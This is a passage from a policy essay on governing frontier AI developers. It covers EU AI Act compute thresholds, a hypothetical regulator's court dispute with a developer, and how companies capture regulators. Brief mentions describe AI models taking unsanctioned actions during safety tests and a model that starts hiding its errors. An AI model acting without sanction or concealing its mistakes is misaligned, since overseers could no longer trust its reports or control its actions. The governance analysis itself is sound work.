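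The developer must first notify the European Commission, whose AI Office handles these cases, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the extra duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It uses criteria such as the model's size, benchmark performance and number of users. A developer may ask for reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, though the decision stays in force during the challenge unless the court suspends it.

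The AI Act puts the burden of acting on the company, because a large model is covered unless its developer persuades the Commission or a judge otherwise. In Victoria, by contrast, the ombudsman had to go to court before anyone would accept her jurisdiction. The AI Act's approach seems right for a fast-moving product, because the company knows most about the model and gains most from a long dispute. But the presumption depends on a number the developer calculates itself, so a regulator needs the power to inspect training records, or the company will in effect decide whether the law applies to it.

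The Commission may change the threshold as technology develops, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, can block the change. As under New Zealand's section 32, the executive can change who is covered and elected politicians can stop it. Moving a general threshold is less open to favouritism than deleting one company's name, though the change will obviously benefit one developer if only that developer has a model between the old threshold and the new one.

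### Models that escape simple definitions

The computing power used to train a model is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one (distillation) and get much of the larger model's ability with far less computation. A developer can also run a model for longer on each answer, which improves results without more training. A statute with only a compute threshold would miss these models, so it needs something like the Commission's power to designate models.

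A model can also cause harm before its release. The unsanctioned actions that the UK's AI Security Institute reported took place during tests, and a developer may use a model inside the company for months before launch. The AI Act is not entirely clear about whether it covers such models. Its rules apply mainly to models that developers place on the EU market. Its preamble excludes some purely internal uses, but also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A lawyer could cite the exclusion to argue that a model that never leaves the company is exempt, and a regulator could cite the statement on systemic risk in reply. A drafter who wants to cover internal use should make the duties start at a stage of training or at first use, rather than at release.

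If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download the model and train it further. A company that makes the model dangerous may have no contact with the original developer. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission proposed to treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. This spares thousands of small firms that make minor adjustments. But removing a model's safeguards can take very little computation, so the rule can miss the most important modifications.

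The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and a developer outside the EU generally has to appoint a representative in the EU. But a court ruling that a statute covers a foreign developer is hard to enforce if the developer has no staff, property or customers in the country. The developer could also stop selling there while its published weights remain available online. To enforce its decisions, a small country's regulator would depend on the size of the country's market or on help from a regulator in the developer's home country.

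### A model just below the threshold

Suppose the imagined Office's statute covers every new model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer used 9 × 10^24 operations to train the version already on the market, which is 10 per cent below the threshold. It then used another 2 × 10^24 to produce the update that worried the testers, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^25.

The developer says that only the latest training counts, and that 2 × 10^24 is far below the threshold. The Office adds the two amounts together and finds that the model is over it. The statute allows both readings, because parliament did not say whether an update's total includes the training of the version it builds on.

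Under the developer's reading, a company could start with 9 × 10^24 training operations and add the same amount five times, releasing an update after each round. The last version would have used 5.4 × 10^25 operations, more than five times the threshold, yet the Office could not have tested any version. A court that considered the threshold's purpose would probably prefer the Office's reading. The Court of Appeal similarly considered purpose as well as wording in Victoria.

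But without a limit, the Office's reading also goes too far. Once a model's total passed 10^25, even a tiny repair would create a new model and require another full test, so a developer might put off fixing a security fault. The statute could count all training toward the total but require a new full test only when the developer has added at least, say, a tenth of the earlier total, or when a short test shows a new dangerous ability. The update in the example added 22 per cent, so it would need a full test.

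Existing laws are clearer than the imagined one. The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used in training. Its preamble describes this as work to improve the model before deployment, so a developer has some room to argue that training after the first release does not count. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, later training by the same developer is part of the same model. California's SB 53 (2025), which has a threshold ten times higher, explicitly counts computation used for later fine-tuning and other material changes.

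The result could change if another company made the update. Its 2 × 10^24 operations would be less than a third of the original model's 9 × 10^24, so under the Commission's guidelines that company would normally not count as the provider of a new model. The original developer would have stopped below the threshold. Even if the testers found the same danger, the Office would need a power to designate the model because of what it can do.

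The figures may also be wrong. If the developer's estimate for the first version left out a tenth of the true computation, that version had already reached 10^25. A developer that aims just below a threshold should have to keep records that let someone else check the total.

### What the Office may do while a court decides

The developer and the Office now go to court over the update. The Office ordered a three-month delay, but the case will last about seven months if it takes as long as the first ruling in Victoria did. The side whose position applies until the court rules will therefore largely get what it wanted.

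If all disputed powers are suspended until the court rules, a developer can release almost any model by raising a plausible doubt about jurisdiction. But if they all stay in force, a company may lose months of sales under an order that the Office had no right to make. At £3 million a day, this developer would lose roughly £630 million over seven months.

Under section 29 of Victoria's Act, no court may stop the ombudsman from investigating or reporting. The Act's immunity clause expressly covers officers who acted in good faith but without jurisdiction. These rules suit the Office's testing work, because a test takes some of the developer's time and requires it to share some information, and a court can order the Office to return or destroy what it obtained.

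They would be too generous for an order that keeps a product off the market. A judge should be able to suspend such an order, and the statute could make it lapse after 28 days unless a judge extends it. If the order lapsed and the court then found that the Office had no jurisdiction, the developer would have lost about £84 million in sales instead of £630 million. Within those 28 days, the judge would only need to ask whether the Office had a serious argument that the statute covered the model, and how bad the harm would be if the judge decided wrongly.

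The answer to the second question depends on how the developer will release the model. If customers will use it through the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off after losing the case, so the judge might allow a limited release to customers whose identity the developer has checked. If the developer plans to publish the weights, nobody can recall them once they are out, so the judge has much more reason to keep the delay in place until the final ruling and to reach that ruling quickly.

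If the court decides that the statute does not cover the update, the Office will have to lift the delay that day. Its testers will still know that the model might help an unskilled attacker break into a power grid. The statute should therefore let the Office warn the grid's operators about what it found, even if it has no power over the model's developer.

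## How could AI companies capture their regulator?

The developer in the imagined case has so far fought the Office with a lawyer's letter and a court challenge, but friendlier methods may serve it better. It could lend engineers to the Office, offer the lead tester a job, partly fund a new laboratory or help legislators draft the next amendment to the statute. Most of this is legal in most countries, and some of it would improve the Office's tests, so it is hard to tell when help becomes capture.

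### What counts as capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). In his account, companies give politicians votes and money in return for favours that only a state can grant, such as limits on new competitors. A few companies that each stand to gain a great deal will organise to get a rule, while the millions of customers who each lose a little will not organise to stop it.

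On this theory, the largest AI developers should welcome strict licensing that smaller rivals cannot afford. Dickinson thinks big technology companies would shape any special rules for AI, and prefers to rely on general law, such as fraud and negligence law. But a company can also gain from weak rules, and a developer that fears delays would be happy to have no regulator.

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). They define capture as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Carpenter argues that anyone alleging capture must first say what the public interest required, in terms that evidence could refute. They must then show that policy moved away from this towards what the industry wanted, that the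 industry intended the shift, and that it did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Suppose the head of the Office dines with the developer's chief executive and a week later cuts the delay from three months to one. A critic would have to show that the danger remained, that the Office's own criteria called for three months, and that the company's pressure explains the change better than another cause, such as a repair to the power grid. A single decision will rarely be enough to prove all this, but twenty decisions that all favor the developer might be, if the critic can see the evidence behind them.

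Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off without the regulator, from weak capture, where the regulator still does more good than harm. It makes little sense to abolish a regulator that is only weakly captured.

### What experts saw in 2024

Early evidence on AI comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, who held 17 interviews (one with a group) in January and February 2024. The interviewees, mostly American, were congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. None worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The researchers showed them a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

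Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, companies' influence over academic research in 10, and their control of information in 9. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, which is close to the opposite of Stigler's prediction. Only three discussed the use of regulation against competitors, and one of them thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees thought American AI policy was not yet captured, though many worried about the industry's influence.

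The counts show how many experts thought a channel important, not how much policy it changed. No rules on general-purpose AI were in force in the United States, the UK or the EU at the time of the interviews, so the experts could say little about how a company captures a working regulator.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a later study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, maps what they regard as industry interference and government complicity. They searched news articles about large AI events and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can show that companies tried to influence policy, but it seldom shows what a government would have done otherwise, which Carpenter's test requires.

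### Models, information and the Boeing case

A regulator needs access to a model to test it, and unless the law requires that access, the company decides how much to give, as it does with the UK's AI Security Institute. Companies can also choose what to disclose. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned how little OpenAI published about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. One interviewee said companies prefer to fight "in the … technical weeds", where they know more and can produce more of the statistics.

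In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) suggests multiplying each hour of testing by two factors, one for the tester's independence and one for the tester's access. The access factor is 1 for full access to the model's weights and 0.2 for use of the ordinary interface, with no view of the model's workings. A fully independent tester who spends 500 hours at the interface therefore scores 100, the same as one who spends 100 hours with full access. Mehta calls the access factors illustrative placeholders, but the formula shows why a company's claim of thousands of hours of outside testing may mean little if the testers lacked independence or access.

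Aviation regulators have longer experience of relying on the companies they regulate for expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do much of its aircraft certification work, partly because it cannot employ enough engineers itself. Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know this. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019 that killed 346 people.

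In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Deceiving a regulator is not the same as capturing it. A House committee had described something closer to capture in 2020, when it reported that FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers. The committee also found that some Boeing employees who acted for the FAA had known of problems and not reported them.

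Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf and by introducing penalties for companies that interfere with them, but it kept the system. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some of the final safety sign-offs for individual 737 MAX aircraft, which the agency had taken over in 2019. A regulator that has relied on a company's engineers for decades may have no quick way to manage without them. An AI regulator would depend on companies' engineers from the start, and it would lack the FAA's long-standing legal right to inspect designs.

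### Jobs on both sides

Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much staff movement mattered in 2024, but several expected it to grow once governments had rules to enforce. One said that whoever wrote the first AI rules would be "highly sought after" by industry. Another recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Higher pay adds to the temptation to move to industry. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives roughly $1 million a year as the benchmark for a high-quality AI engineer, far more than a civil servant earns.

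Research on other agencies is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and colleagues, who studied lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, found in 2015 that those who later joined private law firms had mostly enforced the law more aggressively. The results may differ because firms that want patents value generous examiners, while law firms value lawyers who have shown skill in difficult cases.

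An AI tester shows skill by finding flaws, so a developer's safety team might well prefer to hire a demanding one. But the head of the Office makes few technical discoveries, and a company will remember the head for the decisions that cost it money.

People also move from companies to regulators. In September 2025 the Irish government chose Niamh Sweeney as one of the three members of its Data Protection Commission. She had lobbied for Facebook in Ireland and later worked on public policy for WhatsApp, both owned by Meta. The commission leads EU data protection supervision of Meta, which has its European headquarters in Dublin. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties and other campaigners objected that the appointment damaged the commission's independence, and the Council complained to the European Commission. The Irish government replied that she had been chosen through an open competition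 run by the state's appointments service. The European Commission said that choosing the members was a matter for Ireland.

Both replies address who made the choice, but the critics were worried about the person chosen. The law gave them little support, because Article 52 of the GDPR forbids members to take incompatible work during their term but does not mention what they did before it. In Sweeney's favour, a commissioner who knows how Meta prepares for an investigation may be harder to mislead, and two colleagues share the decisions. The appointment alone does not meet Carpenter's test, because it shows neither a changed decision nor any action by Meta. But the EU's judges have held that people must be able to see a data protection authority as impartial, and appointing a former lobbyist makes that harder, whatever she decides. She could stay out of cases about Meta, but that would leave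 some of the commission's most important work to two members.

### Lobbying over the statute

A company that gets favourable wording into the statute has less need to influence the regulator afterwards. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to raise the EU AI Act's computing threshold and widen its exemption for open-source models. A threshold of 10^26 operations instead of 10^25 would have put the imagined developer's update out of the Office's reach before anyone tested it.

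Wei and colleagues cite a count by Cheng and Tanglis (2024) in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120 per cent in 2023, with industry hiring 85 per cent of them. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024.

Election spending soon far exceeded those sums. In August 2025 a political fund called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress. Meta set up political funds of its own. AI developers don't all back the same side, though. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards, far less than the commitments to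 Leading the Future.

Such a fund can have an effect even without winning an election, because a legislator who is thinking of sponsoring a similar law can see what happened to Bores and choose another subject. That would be a legislator's version of the "prior compliance" that the EU's judges worried about in regulators.

Companies seem to make less use of public comments, the most public route to capture. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments sent to ten US federal agencies about 40 proposed rules or requests for information on AI. They were testing whether companies flood regulators with technical evidence, a tactic known as information capture. Among comments of equal length, those from universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from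 businesses. University commenters cited research about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies achieve information capture through comments alone.

But the number of citations is a poor measure of influence. A developer can present unpublished test results at a private meeting without citing anyone. Trade associations, which usually speak for companies, cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did, so some of the industry's evidence may come through them rather than directly from companies. Tran and colleagues themselves note that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

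### A shared outlook

AI companies can influence a regulator without meeting its officials, through the status of technology executives and engineers. This status came up in seven of Wei and colleagues' interviews. One interviewee said executives promote "the builders" as the only people who understand AI and dismiss outside experts as out of date. Another thought politicians echoed executives' views because they liked being close to a "cool tech CEO".

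The law professor James Kwak has argued that American financial regulators came to identify with the bankers they supervised. None of Wei and colleagues' interviewees saw this among AI regulators, but there were hardly any such regulators to observe. Testers at an AI regulator will often have studied with the developers' safety staff and read the same papers. The two groups may sincerely agree about which dangers matter, and they may be right. But they may also share blind spots, such as testing for help with weapons and not for effects on privacy or jobs.

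Carpenter's test for capture requires intent, so this channel fits it badly. If a regulator's staff and a company's staff believe the same things because they trained in the same laboratories, that isn't capture under the test, but the public could be just as poorly protected.

### A regulator paid for by the industry

A regulator that depends on AI companies for its budget has a reason to keep them happy. In July 2026, the White House was reportedly considering an AI regulator funded this way, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Its members fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

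On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar standards body for frontier AI, led by the United States. He wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was probably only a few years away. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers mounted. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) reported that he hoped to launch it by the end of the year.

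Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House was reviewing it. By 21 July, *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) described support for the idea as growing. According to Thomas, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan at the end of the month. Thomas, who had proposed such a body in April, accepts that only Congress can make membership compulsory and the rules binding. The president could meanwhile sponsor a voluntary version.

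Thomas argues that a private body could pay engineers what they are worth and write rules faster than an agency. He adds that, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a private board offers some independence that a federal agency no longer can. The board members' jobs would have that independence, but the president could dismiss the federal supervisor, who would approve the body's rules and budget and could veto new board members. Courts may also require close supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

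The body's independence from companies is also doubtful. FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry. Thomas wants a similar majority of independents on the AI body's board, but each new independent would need the support of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independents. With ten industry members, five could block any candidate by withholding their votes. Thomas argues that companies will respect people they helped to choose, but they would presumably also avoid choosing anyone known for stopping releases.

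In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, former officials and policy experts Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy identify other gaps. They compare industry funding to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also warn that public members who hold a majority can drift towards the industry as they acquire interests of their own. Access to models currently requires each company's consent for each release, under confidentiality agreements. A body that held unreleased models from every leading laboratory would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies.

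Nguyen and colleagues would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but not for the standards that define what "safe" means. Separate public-interest organisations would do the testing. Companies' funding would run for several years and be tied to access, including access to models used only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw the funding or the access. This deals with the conflict of interest better than counting board seats does. It leaves open who would supply the non-industry money, and a government asked to provide it would regain some of the influence that industry funding was meant to avoid.

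### Competing private regulators

Some people think it is a mistake to have a single regulator. In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that governments license several private regulators and let developers choose among them. The government would set the results it wanted and audit the regulators.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) develops a voluntary version. Developers that joined would be audited each year, and in return nobody could sue them for harm caused by customers who misused their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball accepts that companies often shape the rules of a central regulator, but he also worries that it would give other groups a single place to apply pressure. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies may all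 want to slow down a technology that competes with them. Competing bodies could try different methods, and a developer could leave one that had become slow or needlessly expensive.

Developers might leave a strict regulator for a lenient one. To discourage this, Ball's proposal lets the government revoke the licence of a private regulator that negligently overlooks a developer's failures. All of that regulator's clients then lose their protection from lawsuits, so a careful developer has a reason to avoid a regulator that also certifies careless ones.

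The threat to revoke a private regulator's licence works only if the government is willing to carry it out. Suppose two private regulators oversee five developers, three of which are clients of the more lenient one. Revoking that regulator's licence would expose all three to lawsuits because of one company's failure, and ministers would face intense pressure to accept an apology instead. Something like this may have happened in auditing. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, only four large firms were left. When prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, in 2005, many observers thought the prosecutors had avoided a criminal trial for fear of leaving only three.

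Five possible clients are also too few for a healthy market. A regulator with three clients would lose a third of its revenue if one left, assuming equal fees. Because the worst accidents are rare, a lax regulator could also have a clean record for years. Ball admits that independence from the industry is a "key challenge", since many of the people qualified to run these bodies would come from the AI companies and might still hold shares in them. He suggests making staff sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the boards, and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. A public regulator could adopt all of these rules too.

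### What the three protections leave open

The three protections in the Office's statute were designed to guard against orders, lawsuits and disputes about jurisdiction. They do little to block the channels described here, because a company can mostly use these channels without any of those tactics.

| Channel | Effect of the three protections | Remedy that could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Models and information | None. A company that withholds a model instructs nobody and sues nobody. | A legal right to test models, and staff able to use it |
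| Jobs | Very little. An ordinary job offer is not an instruction. | Cooling-off periods and better pay |
| Industry funding | A no-direction rule bans orders from a funder but not a smaller payment next year. | A levy set by law |
| Lobbying over the statute | A court can clarify vague words but cannot add powers that parliament left out. | Disclosure of meetings and of companies' proposed wording |
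| Shared outlook | None, because nobody needs to apply pressure. | Staff from varied backgrounds and outside review of the tests |

The protections can even help a captured regulator. A no-direction rule would stop a minister from correcting it, and immunity would shield it from liability for carelessly clearing a model. The power to ask a court about its jurisdiction would not help if the regulator's head chose not to use it.

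Compulsory access is probably the most important remedy, because without it a company can decide what the regulator learns. But a right to inspect does little good if the regulator cannot interpret what it finds. If the Office has to borrow the developer's engineers to run the tests, it will repeat the FAA's arrangement. It can still use them to build equipment, provided its own staff choose the tests and write the conclusions. Mehta suggests that laboratory staff who join working groups on reported risks should be subject to recusal rules.

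Cooling-off periods are harder to get right. American law bars senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave the agency, from working for a bank they recently examined. They can still look for work at thousands of other banks. An AI tester may have examined all the leading developers within a year, so the same rule would shut the tester out of most of the field. Suppose the Office pays a tester £150,000 and a developer offers £750,000. A one-year ban costs the tester £600,000 even if the Office keeps paying the old salary, and many specialists would refuse to join on those terms. The Office would lose fewer recruits if it applied a long ban only to its head and most senior staff, and gave testers a shorter one that covered only companies whose models they worked on in their last few months.

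A levy set by law prevents companies from withholding the regulator's funding. Thomas proposes collecting it from the firms that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers, so no single developer would be an important funder. Parliament would fix a minimum and a maximum rate. If those firms' sales came to £50 billion a year, a levy of 0.05 to 0.2 per cent would raise £25 million to £100 million. Someone could exploit a range that wide, so the statute should also say who sets the rate and for how many years.

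Disclosing meetings is easy, but it does not even out the attention that officials give to different groups. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that industry accounted for 77 per cent of the registered meetings on AI held by high-level European Commission members in 2023. The public register made this imbalance visible but did not prevent it. The Office could also publish what each company asked for alongside what the Office then decided. After a few years, a researcher could compare the two across many cases and begin to apply Carpenter's test.

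## Who can correct an independent body when it is wrong?

The rules that stop the minister from interfering with the imagined Office also stop the minister from correcting its mistakes. Suppose one alarming test makes the head too cautious, and hospitals wait a year for a model that would have caught cancers early. Or suppose the testers clear a model they should have stopped. In either case, voters cannot remove the head. They can remove the minister, but the rules bar the minister from intervening, even by phoning the Office.

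### The democratic objection and the usual reply

Independent officials can make honest mistakes, and those who decide alone how much risk a country accepts also face the democratic objection that Germany raised in 2010 and the majority raised in *Trump v. Slaughter*. In Australia, an official inquiry into the financial system said in 1981 that full independence for the central bank would mean "the substitution of bureaucratic for political discretion", according to the Parliament of Australia's *Coalition Senators' Dissenting Report*.

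The best-known reply is the theory of credible commitment, which the political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied to regulators. Mark Thatcher and Alec Stone Sweet also count it among the main reasons governments delegate power to unelected bodies. A government may want a long-term result but be tempted every month to act against it. If it promises low inflation but still controls interest rates, firms and unions will expect a cut before the next election and raise prices and wages in advance. Letting a central bank that ministers cannot instruct set the rates makes the promise believable. Majone compares such a body to a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit and need not obey the person who handed it over.

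The same reasoning applies to the Office up to a point. A government may sincerely promise to keep off the market any model that helps people attack power grids, then be tempted to break that promise when a developer offers it a data centre just before an election. Developers who expect ministers to give way will spend more on lobbying and less on safety.

But the theory works best when people agree on what the government promised and can check whether it is happening. Australia's central bank, the Reserve Bank, aims for inflation of 2 to 3 per cent, yet its decisions are still hard to judge. On 3 November 2026 its board voted six to three to raise interest rates to 4.85 per cent (The Straits Times, *Australian central bank chief signals pause after split decision on latest rate hike*, 2026). Three weeks later, core inflation was reported at 3.8 per cent, which The Business Times' *Australia's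 hot inflation vindicates RBA's hawkish policy stance* treated as proof that the Bank had been right to worry. But unemployment had also reached a five-year high. The Bank's statute requires it to pursue both stable prices and full employment, so its critics and defenders could each cite the law.

An AI regulator has no measure of its performance comparable to the inflation rate for a central bank. If ten years pass without a disaster, the Office may have prevented one, or it may only have delayed harmless models. Its independence would then protect its own opinion about acceptable risk as much as any promise the government made.

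Mehta borrows a partial remedy from banking, "guided discretion". The overseer would have to respond publicly to an index of how fast AI risk is growing, but could depart from it. One component of the index multiplies a model's effective training computation by two factors between 0 and 1, one for how independently the model can act and one for how widely people use it. A model with half the autonomy of the most autonomous system and a tenth of the reach of the most widely deployed one would count for 5 per cent of its computation. Both factors are estimates, so the index would still involve judgement, but the body's head would have to give reasons that others could challenge.

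### What supervisors do with discretion

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, is the most direct defence of wide discretion for AI overseers. Wills defines supervision as an arrangement, common in banking, in which officials can see a company's internal documents, question its staff and decide for themselves when to step in. Developers would have to accept supervision to train models above a certain size. Supervisors might begin by collecting reports and spreading good safety practice, and later delay releases or revoke licences if they found serious dangers.

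Discretion lets supervisors respond to things no legislator foresaw. If an engineer mentions at a meeting that a model has started hiding its errors, a supervisor can ask for a new test the next day. Supervisors can try informal advice before giving orders, and companies have a reason to be frank if it gets them lighter treatment. Supervisors can also learn about models that a developer uses only internally.

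The same freedom lets a supervisor treat two developers differently for no good reason. Wills accepts that decisions may be arbitrary, that companies may not know how to comply, and that supervisors may block useful products or become too deferential to the industry. The reward for frankness seems especially hard to police, because a developer that merely charms its supervisors may get the same lenient treatment as one that confides in them.

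His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, therefore recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would achieve the aim, supervision could achieve it, and the aim matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. A legislator could also apply them to each power separately. An unnecessary request for documents takes some of a developer's staff time, whereas an unnecessary three-month delay costs the imagined developer £270 million. The Office could therefore have wide discretion over what it asks for and tests, and much less over what it forbids.

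### Courts, tribunals, committees and auditors

A court reviewing a regulator's decision normally asks whether the regulator stayed within its powers, followed a fair procedure and reasoned rationally, not whether the decision was the best one. If the Office gave the developer a hearing and had some evidence of danger, a judge would probably uphold the delay even if most experts would have chosen a shorter one.

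A tribunal that hears appeals on the merits can substitute its own decision for the Office's. This would correct more mistakes, but the tribunal would need technical members and time, and the final judgement about risk would pass from one group of unelected people to another. Appeals could also skew the results towards clearance if only developers can bring them. Suppose the Office wrongly delays ten models and wrongly clears ten others. If developers appeal against all ten delays and the tribunal corrects eight, two wrongful delays and ten wrongful clearances remain. A statute that allows appeals on the merits should also let someone appeal against clearances, perhaps a public advocate with access to the test results.

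A parliamentary committee is better placed to notice a pattern, such as every delay last year falling on small developers, and can ask the body's head to explain it. Its members also answer to voters. But the committee cannot reverse a decision, and members from the governing party may use a hearing to pass on the minister's complaints about a pending case. The committee could avoid this by questioning the head only about closed cases.

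Auditors usually check spending and procedure, which is weak evidence of whether the tests were any good. Parliament could also ask for an outside team to draw ten closed cases at random each year, half of them clearances, and repeat the tests from the Office's records. This is one of the few ways to find a wrongful clearance before anyone gets hurt.

Some faults lie in the statute itself, and legislators may not look for them unless the law sets a date for a review. The 2023 review of Australia's Reserve Bank was the first comprehensive one in over 30 years, according to Parliament of Australia's *Views on the bill*, and the reviewers recommended another every five years. Five years is too long for AI, and two or three would be better. A fixed date also prevents a government from launching a review to punish an unwelcome decision. The reviewers' independence matters too. Coalition senators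 complained that the treasurer had accepted all 51 recommendations at once, and that the resulting bill let him decide which members of the Bank's old board would join the new one that sets interest rates.

### An override that the government has to sign

Unlike these methods, a published override lets an elected government overrule the Office for being too cautious, or not cautious enough, even when the Office has its facts right. The government must do so openly and report to parliament.

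Section 11 of Australia's Reserve Bank Act 1959, for example, lets the government override the central bank (AustLII, *Differences of opinion with Government on questions of policy*). If the Treasurer and the responsible board disagree about whether one of the Bank's policies best serves the Australian people, they must first try to reach agreement. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement of its position. The Treasurer may then make a recommendation to the Governor-General, who acts on ministers' advice and can set the policy by order. The Treasurer must tell the board that the government accepts responsibility, and the board must carry out the order. Each house of parliament receives the order and the statements from the government and the board within 15 sitting days.

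The Treasurer therefore cannot act alone, and parliament receives the Bank's objections in the Bank's own words. The order covers the Bank's general policy, so the Treasurer cannot use it to favour one commercial bank. One weakness is that fifteen sitting days can stretch over months if parliament is in recess. Another is that section 11 does not require either house to vote.

The arrangement fails if ministers can apply pressure in secret, because a minister who can get the same result privately has no reason to accept public blame for an override. Section 11 has this weakness, since it does not require anyone to publish what happens while the two sides are trying to agree. If the board gives way at that stage, there will be no order and no statement. An AI statute could close this gap by requiring the Office to announce within a few days that the government has opened the procedure, and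 later to publish what each side proposed.

### Australia's dispute over section 11

No Australian government has used its power to overrule the Reserve Bank. The 2023 review recommended repealing the power, partly for that reason and partly because a government might threaten to use it. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Bill 2023* (2023) would have repealed it. A member of the review panel told the Senate's inquiry that parliament could still pass a law to overrule the Bank, and that parliament should hold this power rather than ministers. A Treasury official added that Japan, Sweden, the United States and the EU give ministers no such power over their central banks.

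Ian Macfarlane, who had run the Bank for ten years, thought repeal would be a big mistake. He said senior officials had been well aware of section 11, and he believed it protected the Bank from everyday meddling because using it was politically demanding. He argued that without it, a government in a crisis would rush through a worse law. Richard Denniss of the Australia Institute, a think tank, warned that ministers might lean on board members privately if they had no open procedure.

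The power may have gone unused because ministers respected the Bank's independence, or because the Bank sometimes gave way before a disagreement became formal. The reviewers' better argument was that a government could threaten to use the power, but repeal would not remove the risk of threats, since a government with a majority can threaten legislation instead.

The repeal failed for political reasons. InvestorDaily reported that the Coalition withdrew its support in September 2024, fearing that the government would fill the new board with allies. The Greens then supplied the votes, and keeping section 11 was one of their conditions. They had first asked the treasurer to impose an immediate interest rate cut, which he refused. The Parliament of Australia's *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (2024) repealed only the first subsection of section 11, about keeping the government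 informed, and put a similar duty in a new section. The Act also frees members of the Bank's new Governance Board from direction by anyone, including the government, subject to other laws. Legislators can combine a no-direction rule with an override in the same way.

The argument returned in November 2026, when The Point's *Recession fears spark calls for Albanese to overturn RBA rate rise* reported that the Australia Institute, its publisher, wanted the government to use section 11 for the first time. The think tank's petition, *Overrule the RBA's latest rate rise and steer Australia away from recession!*, traces the power to 1930, when the central bank refused to fund the government's plan to soften the Depression and the government backed down. A Labor government put the power into law in 1945. The campaign asks ministers to reverse a single decision that three of the board's nine members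 had opposed. This falls well short of the once-a-century conflict Macfarlane had in mind, and using the power this way might make it difficult for a government to refuse the next petition.

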